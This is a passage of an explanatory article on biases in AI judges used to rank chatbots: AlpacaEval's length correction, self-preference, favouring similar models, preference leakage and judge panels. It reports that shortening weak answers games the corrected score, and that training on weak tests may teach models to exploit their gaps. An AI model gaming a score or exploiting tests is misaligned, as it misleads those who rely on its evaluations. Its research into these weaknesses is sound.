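The correction also created a new way to game the score. If a chatbot cut its weak answers very short, the formula attributed the losses to length and discounted them. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this trick raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues then limited how much the formula could attribute to length, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%.

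### Agreement with human votes

The main defence of AlpacaEval was its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the length correction raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest that Dubois and colleagues knew of for any automatic benchmark. Spearman's correlation is

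1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is now the difference between a model's two ranks.

For 38 models, a correlation of 0.98 means the squared differences in rank add up to about 183. That could happen if every model were about two places out, or if one model were 13 places out and the 13 it passed each moved by one. As with UMBRELA's labels, high overall agreement doesn't rule out a serious error about a single system.

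Dubois and colleagues also tried other judges, keeping GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. Each row of the table gives the win rates from one judge.

| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0 | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

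All three judges ranked the five chatbots in the same order, and Claude and Mistral both scored GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. This is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo didn't come first just because it scored its own answers too highly. But Claude's lead over Mistral was 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 15.1 with Claude and only 2.0 with Mistral, so each did better against the other when it was the judge. These five chatbots' scores were far enough apart that the order stayed the same, but scores near the top of a leaderboard are often too close for that.

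### Preference for a model's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own writing and can recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. Each model was then shown one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. In one test it had to choose the better summary, and in another it had to identify its own.

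Three models compared their own summaries with each other's and with summaries written by people. For each pair of models, the average probabilities they gave to their own summaries being better added up to more than 1. At least one model in each pair must therefore have been overconfident, as when both give their own summaries a 60 per cent chance of being better. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly over those written by people.

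GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. After further training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90 per cent of the time, and the better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, and a second test supports that explanation only in part. When the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name, but only on one of the two news collections. Llama 2 showed no clear effect, but it was a poor judge, reversing 89 per cent of its choices when the summaries changed places.

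### Preference for models with similar errors

Some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid self-preference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes, so leaving out the judge isn't enough.

They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in two forms. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the models' written answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key. Similarity had to take accuracy into account, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. The researchers therefore used

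κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right 64 per cent of the time and will choose the same wrong option about 1 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of questions, κ is about 0.42. (The version in the study uses the probabilities that the models give to each option rather than just their final choices.)

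The correlation between the scores a judge gave models and their similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of this could reflect the models' quality, since a weak model is usually less similar to a strong judge. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge, probably because a judge with no answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

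### Models trained on the judge's answers

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. On each set of answers, they trained one copy of each of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the copies against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder questions.

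The preference leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give to the same copies. Suppose the GPT-4o judge gives the GPT-trained copy a win rate of 60 per cent against the Gemini-trained one, while the Gemini judge gives it 40 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above it. The Gemini judge therefore gives the Gemini-trained copy 60 per cent, which is also a fifth above that copy's average, so the score is 20 per cent.

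| Judges and sources of training answers | Small model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen | 1.0% | 2.3% |

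The effect is large whenever Gemini is one of the judges and nearly absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The score measures only how much two judges disagree, so it can't show which one is closer to human judgments. Two judges with the same bias would also score near zero.

Leaving the judge out of the ranking doesn't solve this problem either. Li and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose all their training data, so a leaderboard's organisers may not know which entries were trained on the judge's output.

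### When the judge's own answers are better

A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on medical questions in which Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of its competitors', but the other judges also rated its answers best. To measure favouritism, researchers need to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from the quality of those answers.

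One method keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, all eight placed their own answers higher than the other seven models did. The mean gap was 1.22 places, with individual gaps from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5, despite its 99.4 per cent, placed its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other models did.

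Removing the grading criteria barely changed the average. Showing the name of each answer's author lowered it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions. Hiding names therefore offers little protection against the bias, which doesn't seem to depend on a model being told which answer is its own. More likely, the same standard of quality shapes both the answers a model writes and the judgments it makes.

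*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simpler calculation, comparing a judge's votes for its own family with its votes for other families, can easily mislead. The study used older, openly available models from four families, and no judge graded its own answers, so a judge's votes for its own family went to another model in that family. When Qwen judged, Qwen answers got 62.0 per cent of the available votes, and the other families averaged 46.0. When Yi judged, Yi answers got 49.7 and the others 50.1. Qwen looks biased and Yi doesn't because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. The other families' judges gave Qwen 54.4 and Yi 42.1, so both families got 7.6 points more from their own judge than from the others.

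Two people also compared a sample of the answers. Adjusting for the choices they agreed on did not reduce the effect, but adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced it by 61 per cent. The judge gave an average word piece about twice the probability if it came from a model in the judge's own family rather than another. The judges may therefore have behaved partly like Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under the metric's own model. Awuni and colleagues caution that predictability and quality could have a common cause.

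### A stricter control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much apparent self-preference is incompetence. Earlier studies had counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse. But a model that couldn't solve a problem may also not recognise the right solution, and may vote almost at random. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and measured how often the judge voted for that.

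The table gives some of their results. The second column is the average probability that the judge voted for its own inferior answer. The last column is how much higher that was than the probability that it voted for another model's inferior answer.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
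| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across replications of four earlier studies, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained after this comparison. On news summaries, the task that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 rated other models' inferior summaries more leniently than its own. That result depends on GPT-5 having correctly identified the inferior summaries, so it still relies on a language model's judgement. The results for mathematics and general knowledge are more reliable because those tasks have answer keys, but they are often based on fewer than 100 mistakes per judge.

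Roytburg and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues measured different things, although their findings seem to conflict. The stricter control removes any leniency that the judge also shows to other models' bad answers, including answers with the same mistakes as its own. This suits a test of whether a model favours itself in particular, but leaderboard organisers still have to worry about such leniency because it benefits some entries more than others, as Goel and colleagues found. The tests also used different models, mostly older ones in the stricter study.

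A difference between a judge's average scores for its own text and for other text is not, by itself, reliable evidence of self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares these averages for ten recent judges. GPT-5.5 gave its own text 0.86 points more than other text, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 0.67 points less. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. A judge can also score its own text harshly and still favour it: in the medical test, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

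### Stronger judges and panels

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Larger models also tended to show more of the remaining bias in the stricter study.

Organisers can also average the verdicts of several judges, which dilutes each judge's preference for itself but makes the result depend on who is on the panel. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of judges from four model families with panels in which one judge belonged to the same family as one of the two candidates. Switching panels changed 18.5 per cent of the outcomes, and sharing a family with the judge gave a candidate an overall advantage of 6.7 points. In the AlpacaEval top ten of May 2026, the typical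 gap between neighbours was 1.09 points. The two scales are different, but an advantage of roughly 6.7 points could easily reorder the top of a leaderboard.

Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share. For example, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of how verbose a text was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Adding more models of the same kind would only make that difference more consistent.

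The earlier calculation for averaged translation metrics also applies to panels of judges. If nine equally accurate judges have errors with a correlation of 0.44, their average is only about as precise as that of two independent judges. Organisers would do better to add judges that make different errors, including people, than to keep adding similar models.

### Work held to a human standard

Most of these studies compare models with each other. Epoch AI, a research group, instead tested models on its own staff's work, for which people already had a standard of what was good enough. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the output had to meet the same criteria as an employee's. The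 two best models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a clean, simple one.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard.

The models that Panickssery and colleagues tested favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternatives were written by people. If a judge with the same bias had graded Epoch's tasks, it could have rated its own work above an employee's better work, and an employer who relied on that grade could have replaced the employee by mistake.

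### Answers that a program can check

A program can score some tasks without a judge, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a key or running a piece of code on a set of tests. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the largest Qwen2.5 model, acting as a judge, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's written answers correct and 67 per cent of a much larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scored with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41 per cent right and the Llama model 51 per cent. The formats differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the judge ranked the two models in the opposite order from the key.

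An answer key can contain errors, and code can pass weak tests without working properly. Training a model to pass those tests may also teach it to exploit their gaps. But these errors don't depend on whether the answer resembles the judge's own, and people can find them by solving the problem again or writing more tests. The quality of a letter or a piece of advice depends partly on whether readers find it useful, so the only comparable check is to ask them.
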